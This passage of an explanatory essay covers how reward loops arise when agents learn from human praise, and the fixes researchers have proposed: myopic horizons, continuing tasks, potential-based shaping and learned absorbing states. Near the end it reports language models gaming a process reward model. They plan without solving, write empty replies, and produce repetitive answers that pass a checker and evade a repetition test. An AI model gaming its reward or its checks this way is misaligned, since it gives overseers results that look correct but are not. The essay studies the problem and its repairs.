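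Knox and colleagues call this micromanaging and compare how the agent chooses to how pets and young children do. They defend it partly on practical grounds. Long-horizon methods are easier on the trainer when they work, but they are harder to design, and in 2013 TAMER did better on many complex tasks than the best long-horizon alternatives. The trainer's burden also grows more slowly than the number of states if the model generalizes. The Tetris model, for example, scores each move by how it changes a few features of the board, so one key press changes the prediction for every similar move, and the trainer needs to see only a tiny fraction of possible boards.

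The trainer must also supply the foresight, because a myopic agent does not look for consequences that its trainer has overlooked. If the trainer praises a move that causes trouble 50 moves later, the agent learns to repeat it. Knox and Stone accept that performance will depend on what the trainer knows, and the Tetris comparison shows how much this can matter. The human-trained agent stopped improving at about 66 rows per game, while one of the programs that learned without a human trainer reached 586,103 after 3,000 games.

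How serious this is depends on the task. An agent can easily play three thousand practice games of Tetris, but a car cannot learn to drive by crashing thousands of times, so the quick start is worth more in driving. Sometimes the trainer's wishes define the task, as with the person who wants the blocks piled up at the far right, and then the agent has no better standard to meet. Where an outside standard does exist, an agent with γ set to 0 has no way to get past the trainer's limits.

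The view also assumes that people judge actions by their consequences, but most of Sophie's teachers also used rewards as hints. Knox and Stone estimate that people can judge individual actions when several seconds pass between them but not when several actions happen each second. TAMER handles fast tasks by spreading each signal over the last few actions, so an action may get credit that belongs to a nearby one. Knox and Stone also suspect that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, in which case a key press partly reflects the agent's progress. Their program accounts for this by giving recent signals more weight.

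### The loops stay in the reward model

Setting γ to 0 stops the agent from following loops but does not remove them from the reward model. If someone saved one of the maze models trained at γ = 0 and later planned with it at high γ, the robot would circle, much as the mountain car did.

A defender of the view can reply that the later user has misinterpreted the model. Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that a function learned from human reward is "not an exact replacement" for a programmer's reward function. The learned function already indicates which action to take, so planning with it is unnecessary. On this account, the designer should store the model with its γ, as one stores a measurement with its unit, and should collect new feedback for an agent with a longer horizon.

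The reply is consistent, but a programmer's reward function describes the same task even when used with a different planner or agent, while a myopic model of human reward describes only which actions to choose in situations the trainer saw, or similar ones. If the robot's body or surroundings change, the feedback may have to change too.

### The advice, and what designers do now

In 2012, Knox and Stone suspected that γ = 0 would be best for common episodic tasks, with or without a goal. By the time of their longer article, they had seen long-horizon training succeed when the task was continuing, and they qualified their advice. If a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, they advised having the agent either learn myopically or treat the task as continuing. They suggested "myopic learning for current applications" and long-horizon learning for research. They expected most real tasks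 to be too large for an agent to plan over every state, and their agents had learned less reliably at high γ when they could not plan that way.

Some designers who train agents only on human reward still follow this view. *CREW* (2024), a software platform for research on people and agents working together, describes TAMER and its neural-network successor Deep TAMER as using the feedback model as a "one-step myopic value function". *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a study of feedback through tone of voice, implements TAMER with γ = 0 and trains a separate reward model for each of the agent's four actions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as "reward replacement" because the agent maximizes predicted human reward instead of a task reward.

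*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used γ = 0.99 instead. Fifty people each rated an agent for ten minutes by moving a mouse up and down over a window, so that every step got a rating. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to imitate the ratings, then supplied them for another ten minutes. The agent's reward was the sum of the rating and the task's own reward. In a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek, the task gave +10 for success and −1 for every step, and each episode lasted at most 15 seconds.

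The penalty of −1 matters more here than the value of γ. According to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of feedback, the ratings run from −1 to +1. If the agent adds them unscaled, even the highest rating at every step only cancels the penalty, so no loop can earn more than 0 per round. In the third task, a bowling game, every episode has ten rolls, and the agent cannot prolong it. The penalty and the fixed episode length therefore kept the long horizon safe from positive circuits, regardless of how the 50 people gave feedback.

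Averaged over all trainers, the agents' success rate in the two harder games was up to 40 points above that of an improved, myopic Deep TAMER. In bowling, where each roll's result is immediate, all the methods did about equally well. This fits the idea that a longer horizon helps when consequences are delayed, but the comparison doesn't isolate the horizon, because the myopic agent also learned without the task's own reward and from the older kind of feedback, with separate good and bad signals. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave open whether a long horizon would help an agent that learns only from its trainer's praise, the case Knox and Stone's advice was about.

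## Second view: keep the long horizon and treat the task as continuing

Knox and Stone also allowed a long horizon, as long as the agent experiences the task as continuing. On this view, the problem is how the episode ends, not the generous trainer or the high γ. Ending the episode at the goal cuts off later praise, which penalizes success. Knox and Stone describe an agent that reaches the goal as "exiting a world rich with positive reward" and propose making the goal lead to more chances for praise.

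### What a generous trainer adds to the return

Suppose two trainers want the same behavior, but one gives c more reward than the other on every step. Would an agent learn the same policy from both?

In a continuing task it would. The agent collects the extra c on every step forever, so its return from any state rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

This amount is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest return doesn't change. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, every policy's return rises by 50.

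In an episodic task the agent collects the extra c only until the episode ends. A run of T steps gains

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

which grows with T whenever c is positive. For c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the gains in the maze would be:

| Length of the run | Gain in return |
|---|---|
| 19 steps (the shortest route) | 8.7 |
| 38 steps | 15.9 |
| 300 steps | 47.5 |
| endless | 50 |

A robot that never finishes therefore gains about 41 more than a robot that takes the shortest route, even though the two trainers agree completely on how to walk through the maze.

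*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme case. In a grid maze with a reward of −1 per step, the best policy is to reach the goal as fast as possible. Adding 2 to every reward turns each −1 into +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal.

The result also means that an agent can't learn anything from a reward that is the same on every step of a continuing task. Punishing every step regardless of what the robot does could make it hurry in the episodic maze, but gives every policy the same return in the continuing maze. The programmer's usual rule of −1 per step and 0 for the step that reaches the goal still works in the continuing maze, because it differs only by a constant from a rule of 0 per step and +1 at the goal.

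Real trainers do not raise every reward by the same amount. They praise some steps, ignore others and punish a few. Knox and Stone wrote in 2013 that positivity "should not" cause the same problem in continuing tasks, but in their 2014 article they wrote more cautiously that it "may not".

### Turning the goal into a move to the start

The conversion changes one thing in the agent's description of the maze. In the episodic version, the step into the water leads to an absorbing state, which is worth 0, so the agent values that step at its immediate reward alone. In the continuing version, the same step leads to the start cell, so its value is

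(predicted reward for the step into the water) + γ × (value of the start cell).

The trainer sees no change on the screen, because the robot already went back to the start after each success. The only difference is that the agent now credits the last step of each trip with the praise from the next trip. Knox and Stone say the task can still be thought of as episodic, and the conversion as "tricking the agent".

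Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each of the 19 correct steps and γ is 0.99. In the continuing version, a robot that always takes the correct step earns +1 per step forever, so the start cell is worth 100. The last step is then worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth only 50.

A designer could get the same behavior without moving the robot by rewarding it in the absorbing state. If the agent's values are accurate, a reward of (1 − γ) times the value of the start cell on every step after the end gives the same return as starting again. In the example, this reward is 1 per step, the same as the route earns. The value of the start cell rises and falls with how much the trainer praises, and the value of finishing changes with it, so the designer doesn't have to guess how large a bonus the goal needs.

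On this view, the conventional value of 0 after a task ends is also an assumption. Knox and Stone consider a positive value arguably closer to biology, because an animal that finishes one activity can usually gain something from another. They did not test positive values directly.

Making the task continuing also strengthens the incentive to be quick. If the trainer gives +1 only on arrival and γ = 0.99, a 19-step route in the episodic maze is worth 0.83 and a 21-step route 0.82, a difference of about 2%. In the continuing maze they are worth 4.80 and 4.30, a difference of about 12%, because the faster robot also arrives sooner on every later trip.

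### VI-TAMER, an agent that plans over the whole maze

Knox and Stone tested this view with VI-TAMER, the program that had already controlled the robots in the episodic maze. Like TAMER, it learns a reward model from key presses, but it chooses actions using value iteration, a standard planning method.

Value iteration stores one number per cell, V, which estimates the return the robot can get from there. All the numbers start at 0. To update a cell, the program looks at the four possible moves and sets

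V(cell) = the largest value of [predicted reward for the move + γ × V(next cell)].

One sweep applies this rule to all 30 cells. VI-TAMER runs a sweep every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 sweeps and 4,800 move evaluations per 0.8-second step. It overwrites each old value immediately, so cells later in the same sweep use the new one. When the robot has to move, it takes the move with the highest predicted reward plus γ times the next cell's current value.

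Ordinary value iteration runs until the values stop changing, but in VI-TAMER any key press may change the rewards before then. VI-TAMER therefore runs four processes at the same time. One chooses the robot's moves, one sweeps through the cells updating their values, one divides the credit for each key press among the robot's recent steps, and one updates the reward model with each step once it is too old to receive more credit.

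After the reward at the water changes, the value of the start cell can respond within 19 sweeps, or less than half a second. The values take longer to settle completely, because at γ = 0.99 the 40 sweeps in one step are guaranteed only to cut the remaining error to about two thirds. Knox and Stone fixed the interval between sweeps at 20 milliseconds so that a faster computer would not make the robot plan better.

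### The maze experiment, repeated as a continuing task

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment, but reaching the goal now sent the agent back to the start. They recruited 25 people for each value of γ and replaced one who had not followed the instructions. After removing trainers by the same rules as before, they had 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23 left at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. This time the removals are unlikely to have hidden many failures at high γ, since only 4 of the 18 came from the groups with γ = 0.99 or 1.

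The sessions were longer than before, up to ten trips or 450 steps. To keep the results comparable, Knox and Stone counted only the first five trips within the first 300 steps.

Robots with any γ below 1 now succeeded at similar rates. The rate was highest at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 robots (83%) reached the water all five times, compared with 14 of 20 (70%) at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 (52%) at γ = 1. In the episodic maze, 5 of 10 had done so at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1.

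No two groups differed significantly, though γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 came closest (p = 0.0574). This is weak evidence that the groups were equal, because with groups of this size even a 30-percentage-point gap did not reach the usual 0.05 level. Gaps of 10 or 20 points between the other groups could easily have gone undetected. The experiment does show that success no longer fell steeply toward high γ.

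Another weakness of the comparison between the episodic and continuing mazes is that the trainers came from different groups of workers at different times. However, more skillful trainers are unlikely to explain the improvement at high γ, because the later group did somewhat worse than the earlier one at γ = 0, where the conversion can't matter. Knox and Stone also randomly assigned trainers to the two versions of a maze with an added pit, at γ = 0.99, and VI-TAMER again did much better in the continuing version.

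In the continuing maze, the link between γ and the trainers' balance of praise and punishment mostly disappeared. In the episodic maze, trainers of successful robots had been much harsher at high γ. Among trainers whose robots made all five trips in the continuing maze, the correlation between γ and the ratio of positive to negative reward was −0.06 (p = 0.66) when Knox and Stone left out γ = 1, and −0.32 (p = 0.005) when they included it.

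The relation between praise and success also reversed from the episodic maze. At γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9, trainers with more successful robots gave more praise relative to punishment, with correlations above 0.59 in each group, as one would expect if people praise a robot that does well. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, the correlation was positive but not significant.

Knox and Stone call the γ = 0.99 group the first known case of people successfully training a long-horizon agent with live reward. The artificial limb used the same γ, but its steps were so short that its horizon was only about half a second. Agents trained at γ = 0.99 also did better than the others when Knox and Stone moved them off the usual route or blocked that route.

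Knox and Stone kept γ = 1 only for comparison, since it makes little sense in a task without an end. The sum c/(1 − γ) is undefined there, and the route through the goal has an infinite return, as does every positive circuit, so comparing returns no longer identifies a useful policy. VI-TAMER's values also never settle, because each sweep can add more reward to every cell. About half the robots still succeeded. VI-TAMER's values include reward from only as many future steps as its sweeps have covered, so it presumably behaved like an agent with a long but finite horizon.

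Knox and Stone also made the mountain car task continuing and trained new agents on the same 19 frozen reward models. The cars reached the top sooner than in the episodic version at every γ from 0.3 upward, by about 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. Because both versions used the same models, differences between trainers can't explain this improvement. But the cars still drove poorly above γ = 0.9. Unlike VI-TAMER, the agents' learning algorithm mainly updated states near the car's current one.

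### Loops that survive the conversion

Converting the task to a continuing one removes the penalty for finishing, but a loop can still have the highest return, depending on how evenly the trainer gives praise.

If the trainer gives every correct step the same reward and every wrong step a lower one, an agent that always takes the correct step gets the highest available reward on every step, so no other policy can do better at any γ below 1. This result applies to every trainer in the corridor example, even one who gives +0.9 for a step back and +1 for a step forward. In the episodic corridor, that trainer could train only an agent with γ below 0.09.

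The agent can prefer looping to finishing when the trainer praises some parts of the route more than others. When γ is near 1, the agent favors the behavior with the highest average reward per step, so it will keep reaching the goal only if the route through the goal and back to the start earns at least as much per step as the best loop.

Consider a corridor of ten steps from the start to the goal, after which the robot begins again. The trainer rewards the first step of each trip with +1, ignores steps back, and praises the other nine correct steps only now and then, so that the model predicts a reward of p for each of them. The robot can walk the whole route, or it can step back and forth between the first two cells and earn 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The returns from the start are:

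- for the route, [1 + p(γ + γ² + … + γ⁹)]/(1 − γ¹⁰)
- for the loop, 1/(1 − γ²)

As γ approaches 1, the route is better when (1 + 9p)/10 is larger than 1/2, which means when p is above 4/9. At lower γ the limits are:

| γ | The robot walks the route if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.44 |

A trainer can cross this limit just by losing interest in a robot that has learned its task, because each step without feedback moves the model's prediction about a fifth of the way to 0. If the trainer keeps praising the first step of each trip with a key press but gives no feedback afterward, a prediction of 1 for the other steps drops to 0.51 after three trips and to 0.41 after four. At γ = 0.99, the robot then begins to shuffle back and forth at the start. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so this kind of fading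 praise is plausible.

The robot can also leave the route if the trainer stops pressing keys. The predictions along the route then fade, while those for some stretch the robot no longer visits still reflect the praise given there early in training. Once the route is worth less per step than that stretch, the robot returns to the stretch.

These relapses are much easier to repair than the loops in the episodic task. In the ten-step corridor, a single punishment for the step back lowers its prediction from 0 to −0.2. The loop then averages 0.4 per step and the route 0.47, so the robot sets off again. Continued silence also works, because it lowers the predictions in the loop. In the episodic corridor, where every forward step earns +1, the trainer would have to lower the prediction for the step back below −0.97 at γ = 0.99, which takes 16 punishments in a row at one key press per step back.

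As in the episodic maze, though, a trainer who keeps praising the correct step in each lap will hold the robot in the loop.

### Endings when people compare clips

Researchers also often collect human judgments by showing a person two short clips of an agent's behavior and asking which is better. They fit a reward model so that the preferred clips tend to have the higher total reward, then train an agent on that model. How episodes end matters here too, because comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to every reward. If each clip has 20 steps, adding c to every reward adds 20c to both totals and leaves their difference unchanged. Knox and colleagues show that a reward model and its shifted copy fit the comparisons equally well, even when an agent trained on one would learn to finish and an agent trained on the other would learn to stay away from the goal.

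The designer can avoid the problem by making every run from a given state the same length, either by treating the task as continuing or by fixing the number of steps in each episode. A constant added to every reward then changes every policy's return by the same amount.

Christiano and colleagues did both in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. Their stated reason was different. Ending an episode when a robot falls over gives the agent information about the task, even if nobody rewards or punishes the fall. If the predicted reward is mostly positive, a fall cuts it off, and the agent learns to stay upright without human help. The maze robot avoids the water for the same reason, but here the episode ends in a failure that the designer wants the agent to avoid.

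To make sure the agent learned only from human feedback, Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes. For the robots, they replaced early endings with a penalty for leaving the normal range, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. For the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or a game ended. The games still restarted, but the agent experienced them as one continuous episode, much as the robot does in the continuing maze.

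Loops could still form. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the beginning of training, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never scored any. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. This fits the condition from the corridor, since a reward model trained only on early clips is unlikely to reward scoring more than a long, safe rally.

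Knox and colleagues object that researchers often force a fixed length without explaining how it affects which policies come out best. They make the same complaint about projects that settle the unknown constant in other ways, such as normalizing the learned rewards. They suggest keeping the ending and fixing the reward after it at 0. The data must then include some clips in which the episode ends before the clip's last step. An added constant counts for fewer steps in these clips than in clips that run to full length, so the comparisons can reveal it.

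In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with simulated preferences, the standard method did worse without these early endings. Its performance also dropped severely when Knox and colleagues removed clips with early endings from comparisons made by people. They call their remedy imperfect because it assumes people see the time after the end as worth nothing. Someone who thinks a finished agent is free to do other useful work would judge the clips differently.

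Language model developers still train on episodes that end. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an episode ends when the model produces a special symbol that closes its response, which can then be rewarded. If the reward comes only at the end, the model can't collect more by looping. Responses can still grow long, because more reasoning can improve accuracy on hard problems, so some developers penalize length. LEASH, for example, raises the penalty when responses exceed a target length and lowers it when they are shorter.

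A conversation with many replies could bring the problem back, since a model that added up approval over the whole conversation might gain by prolonging it. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that the methods used to train ChatGPT and similar systems optimized each reply separately. This effectively sets γ to 0 between replies, so those developers paired an episodic task with the myopic agent that Knox and Stone recommended for such tasks.

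## Third view: change the reward values so that loops do not pay

Programmers encountered positive circuits in rewards they had written themselves, years before Knox and Stone studied human trainers. They changed the reward and left the horizon and the end of the episode as they were. Their best-known method guarantees that adding extra reward won't make a bad policy optimal. However, it assumes that the agent already has another reward that defines the task, and a trainer's praise is often the only reward the agent gets.

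### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained rider would almost never reach a distant goal by chance, so they added a reward for riding toward it, a technique called shaping. Because they did not punish riding away from the goal, the agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal. The reward-focused trainers in Loftin and colleagues' sessions similarly praised correct actions and ignored wrong ones.

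Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list robot soccer as another case where shaping failed. A bonus for each touch of the ball, for instance, would encourage looping, because a robot could keep tapping the ball and never shoot.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, model the bicycle as moving along a row of four positions, the last of which leads to the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and γ is 1. If the programmer adds 3 to every move toward the goal, a move forward gives +2 and a move back still gives −1. The bicycle can then earn 1 per round forever by riding forward and back.

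Klassen's repair also subtracts 3 from the reward for every move away from the goal. A round then earns 2 − 4 = −2, as it did before the programmer added the bonus. The bonus now depends only on where the bicycle is. The four positions are worth 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the bonus for a move is the value of the new position minus the value of the old one.

### A bonus that depends on position

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of its ordinary reward, a bonus of

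γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The terms in between cancel, so if the agent has returned to its starting state s, the total is (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). This is zero at γ = 1 and, if the potentials are not negative, never positive at lower γ.

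Designers often choose negative potentials, though, such as minus the distance to the goal. Ten steps from the goal, with γ = 0.99, stepping back and forth then earns a bonus of (0.9801 − 1) × (−10), or about 0.2 per round. This positive circuit is harmless because, with discounting, repeating it forever earns a total bonus of 10, the same as walking to the goal.

The two totals match because the total bonus is −Φ(start) for every policy, provided that the potential of the absorbing state is 0. If the agent finishes, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero because the goal's potential is zero, and if it never finishes, the term approaches zero as n grows. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal for the same reason.

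Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, any change to the reward other than the potential form or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a wrong policy the best one in some task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this by working out which changes are safe in a particular task. A designer who knows the exact maze therefore has more options than the potential form.

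Choosing a useful potential also takes knowledge of the task. In one test, Ng and colleagues put the start and the goal in opposite corners of a grid, where each move went in the intended direction only 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal, in cells, by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. This required knowing where the goal was, which is what a trainer is supposed to teach the agent.

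### What the trainer's praise would lose

A trainer's praise rarely has this form. At γ = 1, the rewards for a step and its reversal would have to sum to zero, pushing against a wall would have to earn nothing, and every route from one cell to another would have to earn the same total praise.

The corridor shows how far typical praise is from this. As before, a step forward earns 1 and a step back earns w. Each reward is the sum of a part that changes sign with the direction, (1 − w)/2, and a part that the agent earns in either direction, (1 + w)/2.

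| Reward for a step back (w) | Part that depends on direction | Part earned on every step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | ±1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | ±0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | ±0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.9 | ±0.05 | 0.95 |

The middle column is a difference in position, so it sums to zero over any loop at γ = 1. The last column is the reward the agent collects by moving back and forth. For a trainer who punishes half of the mistakes, a designer could compute both parts from the reward model, drop the 0.25 and keep the ±0.75. The agent would then finish the corridor at every γ below 1.

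In a maze with several routes, the split would discard the trainer's preferences among routes along with the excess praise. Suppose the trainer wants the robot to go around a wet patch, and so praises the long way and ignores the short way. Both routes begin and end in the same cells, so a potential has to assign them the same total. The trainer's preference therefore ends up in the part that the designer drops.

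If the designer converted the praise more strictly, into exactly γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the agent had no other reward, every policy would have the same return, −Φ(start). A robot that walked to the water would get the same return as one that pushed against a wall forever. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies set by another reward, and Knox and Stone's maze had no other reward.

The method is therefore better suited to tasks that have their own score, such as Tetris. The trainer then gives advice, and bad advice can slow the agent's learning but can't change which policy is best. This also means the trainer can't override the score. If the trainer wanted the blocks piled up at the far right, the agent would go back to clearing lines once it had learned enough.

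The theory describes one kind of trainer whose feedback would be safe without a second reward. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the highest return the agent can still get from each state. The ordinary reward plus the bonus is then 0 for the best move and negative for every other move, so no loop can earn a positive total at any γ, and even a myopic agent chooses well. A trainer could produce the same numbers by never praising and by punishing each wrong move in proportion to the harm it does. Loftin and colleagues' sessions showed that people seldom teach this way.

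### Charging for every step

A designer can skip the potential and subtract a fixed amount k from every reward. In the corridor at γ = 1, the shuffle no longer gains reward when k is at least (1 + w)/2, the last column of the table. Since the designer doesn't know w in advance, it is safest to subtract the highest reward the model could predict, so that no step has a positive reward. The −1 per step in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek games of Zhang and colleagues worked this way. In a continuing task, subtracting a constant would have no effect on which policy is best.

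Even if trainers use only the punishment key, the agent needs a negative reward on steps that nobody has judged. Knox and Stone's reward model starts with all predictions at 0, so an unpunished loop and an unpunished walk to the water both earn 0. A single mistaken punishment on the route to the water then makes the loop the better option.

A large charge can also outweigh the trainer's preferences. Suppose the trainer prefers a 23-step route around the wet patch and gives +1 for each of its steps, while the direct route of 19 steps earns no praise. With γ = 1 and a charge of k per step, the long route is worth 23 − 23k and the direct one −19k, so the robot takes the long route only if k is below 5.75. If a designer sets k to 10 to be safe, the robot takes the direct route despite the praise.

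The more serious problem is that a penalty on every step makes every ending attractive, including a failure. Suppose a robot is two steps from a pit and ten steps from the water, and every step carries a penalty of 1. At γ = 0.99 the total discounted penalty is about 9.6 for walking to the water and about 2 for walking into the pit, so the robot heads for the pit. To prevent this, the trainer would have to add a penalty of more than 7.6 to the step into the pit. With one goal and no pit, the step penalty is a simple and effective fix. Where an episode can also end badly, as in the maze with a pit that Knox and Stone built later, the designer has to know which endings are failures.

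### Paying the agent after the end

The opposite repair makes the ending worth something. As Knox and Stone suggested, a designer can replace the absorbing state's usual 0 with a positive reward, here a fixed b on every step after the end. This adds γb/(1 − γ) to the value of the step that reaches the goal. The earlier condition for finishing was that the extra reward at the goal exceed γr/(1 − γ), where r is what the loop earns per step, so the new condition is simply

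b > r.

The threshold no longer depends on the discount factor. For a loop worth 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99, a one-time bonus at the goal had to exceed 49.5, but a reward b given at every step after the end only has to exceed 0.5. In the corridor with w = −0.5, where finishing needed a bonus of 23.6, a b of about 0.24 is enough.

A single value for all endings has the same weakness as a charge, because the agent would get the same reward for ending in the pit as for ending at the water. Each kind of ending needs its own value, and the designer would rather learn those values than guess them.

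### The same fault in rewards learned from demonstrations

Researchers who train agents to imitate an expert have also run into this problem, even with no trainer pressing keys to give rewards. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. For each step, it outputs D, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the step is to have come from the expert. The agent gets a higher reward for steps with a higher D, so it is rewarded for acting like the expert.

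There are several ways to turn D into a reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice can matter as much as the demonstrations when the episode ends.

| Reward for a step | Sign | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | staying in the episode |
| log D | always negative | ending the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | ending early at the start of training, when D is low for most of the agent's steps |

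Their example of the always-positive reward has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Moves from 1 to 2 make up half of each run, so the discriminator can't tell the expert's from the agent's, and D is 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's run and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never moves from 2 back to 1, so that move gets a reward of about 0.

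Kostrikov and colleagues compute rewards of about 0.3 for the move from 1 to 2 and 0.477 for the move to the goal. At γ = 0.99, these rewards give the expert's run a return of 0.77 and the detour a return of 1.06. At that γ, the expert's run would have the higher return only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63%. With these rewards, direct imitation has the higher return only when γ is below about 0.73, so the imitating agent needs a shorter horizon for the same reason that the praised robot does.

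The sign of the reward alone can account for a substantial part of an agent's apparent skill. In an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every step, so that it carried no information about the expert. The agent then earned the same positive reward on every step and could gain only by keeping the episode going. It scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than a program that copied the expert's actions directly.

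To fix this, they learn the reward of the absorbing state. They add a marker to each state's description, set to 0 before an episode ends and 1 afterward, and include the time after the end in both the expert's and the agent's recordings. The discriminator then scores the absorbing state like any other state. If the expert's runs end at a goal, the agent resembles the expert when it is in the absorbing state, so it earns reward there.

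They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to touch one of three blocks as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. With the always-positive reward and the usual reward of 0 after the episode ended, the agent failed completely to reproduce the demonstrated behavior. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the full method, learned it quickly.

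The absorbing state alone may not explain that contrast, because the full published method also uses the reward that can take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues compared that reward with and without a learned absorbing-state value and concluded that the agent still needs the learned value to avoid ending episodes early. They also found that computing the value of the ending in one step, as γ/(1 − γ) times its reward, was much less stable than letting the agent learn it through repeated updates.

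Demonstrations show how the task ends, but the trainer's key presses in the maze do not cover the ending, because the robot returns to the start as soon as an episode ends. A designer could let the robot sit in the water for a few steps so that the trainer can praise it there. In Knox and Stone's model, one press would raise the prediction for that state to 0.2, which at γ = 0.99 is worth 0.2 × 99, or about 20. Two presses would be worth about 36, more than the 23.6 that the corridor requires. However, one stray press of the reward key while the robot sits in a pit would also be worth about 20.

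### Per-step rewards for language models

A language model can't gain by looping if its only reward comes at the end of its response. If that reward is +1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, a response that never reaches an answer earns 0. The model also can't return to an earlier state, because its state is the question plus everything it has written so far.

Some developers use a process reward model, which scores every step of the reasoning, because a model learns slowly from one signal per response. This is much like a human reward model scoring every move. If the training adds up these scores, the model can raise its total by writing many similar steps that each score well, even though its state never repeats. The mountain car exploited its reward model in a similar way, by returning to nearly the same states.

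Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced a failure of this kind to adding up the rewards. They trained a process reward model on a dataset in which people had marked whether individual reasoning steps were correct, then used it to train three Qwen2.5 language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

One of their examples is a response with three planning steps followed by six solution steps. The planning steps earned 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, for a total of 2.71. The solution contained errors, and its six steps together earned −0.17, so the response would have scored higher if it had stopped after planning. Adding up the rewards makes the planning steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

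Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step rewards with the minimum. Every step up to and including the lowest-scored one gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0. They took the idea from researchers who use process reward models to pick the best of many finished answers, often by comparing each answer's lowest step score. In the nine-step example, the new rule makes every step less likely and lowers the probability of the first incorrect step the most. Adding well-scored steps can't raise the minimum, so a loop of them doesn't increase the reward.

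The researchers compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems. The untrained model averaged 39.5%. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to around 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. The paper reports an average of 49.3% for the best saved version, but the five scores listed for that version average 48.3%, the same as for a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. Training on process rewards was faster, though, reaching a given accuracy in about 30% of the steps that the other model needed.

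Ng and colleagues' rule suggests another way to keep per-step rewards without the loops. Each step could earn the change in the estimated chance of a correct answer. A step that repeats earlier work doesn't change the estimate, so it would earn nothing.

The minimum protected the model only temporarily. At about step 270 of training on process rewards alone, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising, and this happened in every such run. The model had learned to write empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Happy Birthday." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether another follows. The minimum may add to the problem, since an extra step can lower a response's value but never raise it. That favors short responses, just as an always-negative reward favors ending early.

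To stop this, they supplied correct answers for a random tenth of the training problems and rewarded the model for matching them. This run remained stable and averaged 53.3%, the best result for that model. Most of its lead came from one set of problems, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four sets, it was less than one point ahead. The mixture also led by two to four points on the two other base models, so a real but smaller benefit is plausible.

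Repetition came back when the researchers doubled the process rewards in this mixed training. At step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses 0 instead of +1, but this helped little because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition test did not detect.

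## Fourth view: human praise is not a reward to be added up

Changing the horizon, the ending or the reward values still leaves the agent trying to collect praise, and other researchers think that is the mistake. In their view, people praise and punish to tell a learner what to do, and they expect it to work out the lesson. They think an agent that circles for more praise has misunderstood what the praise meant.

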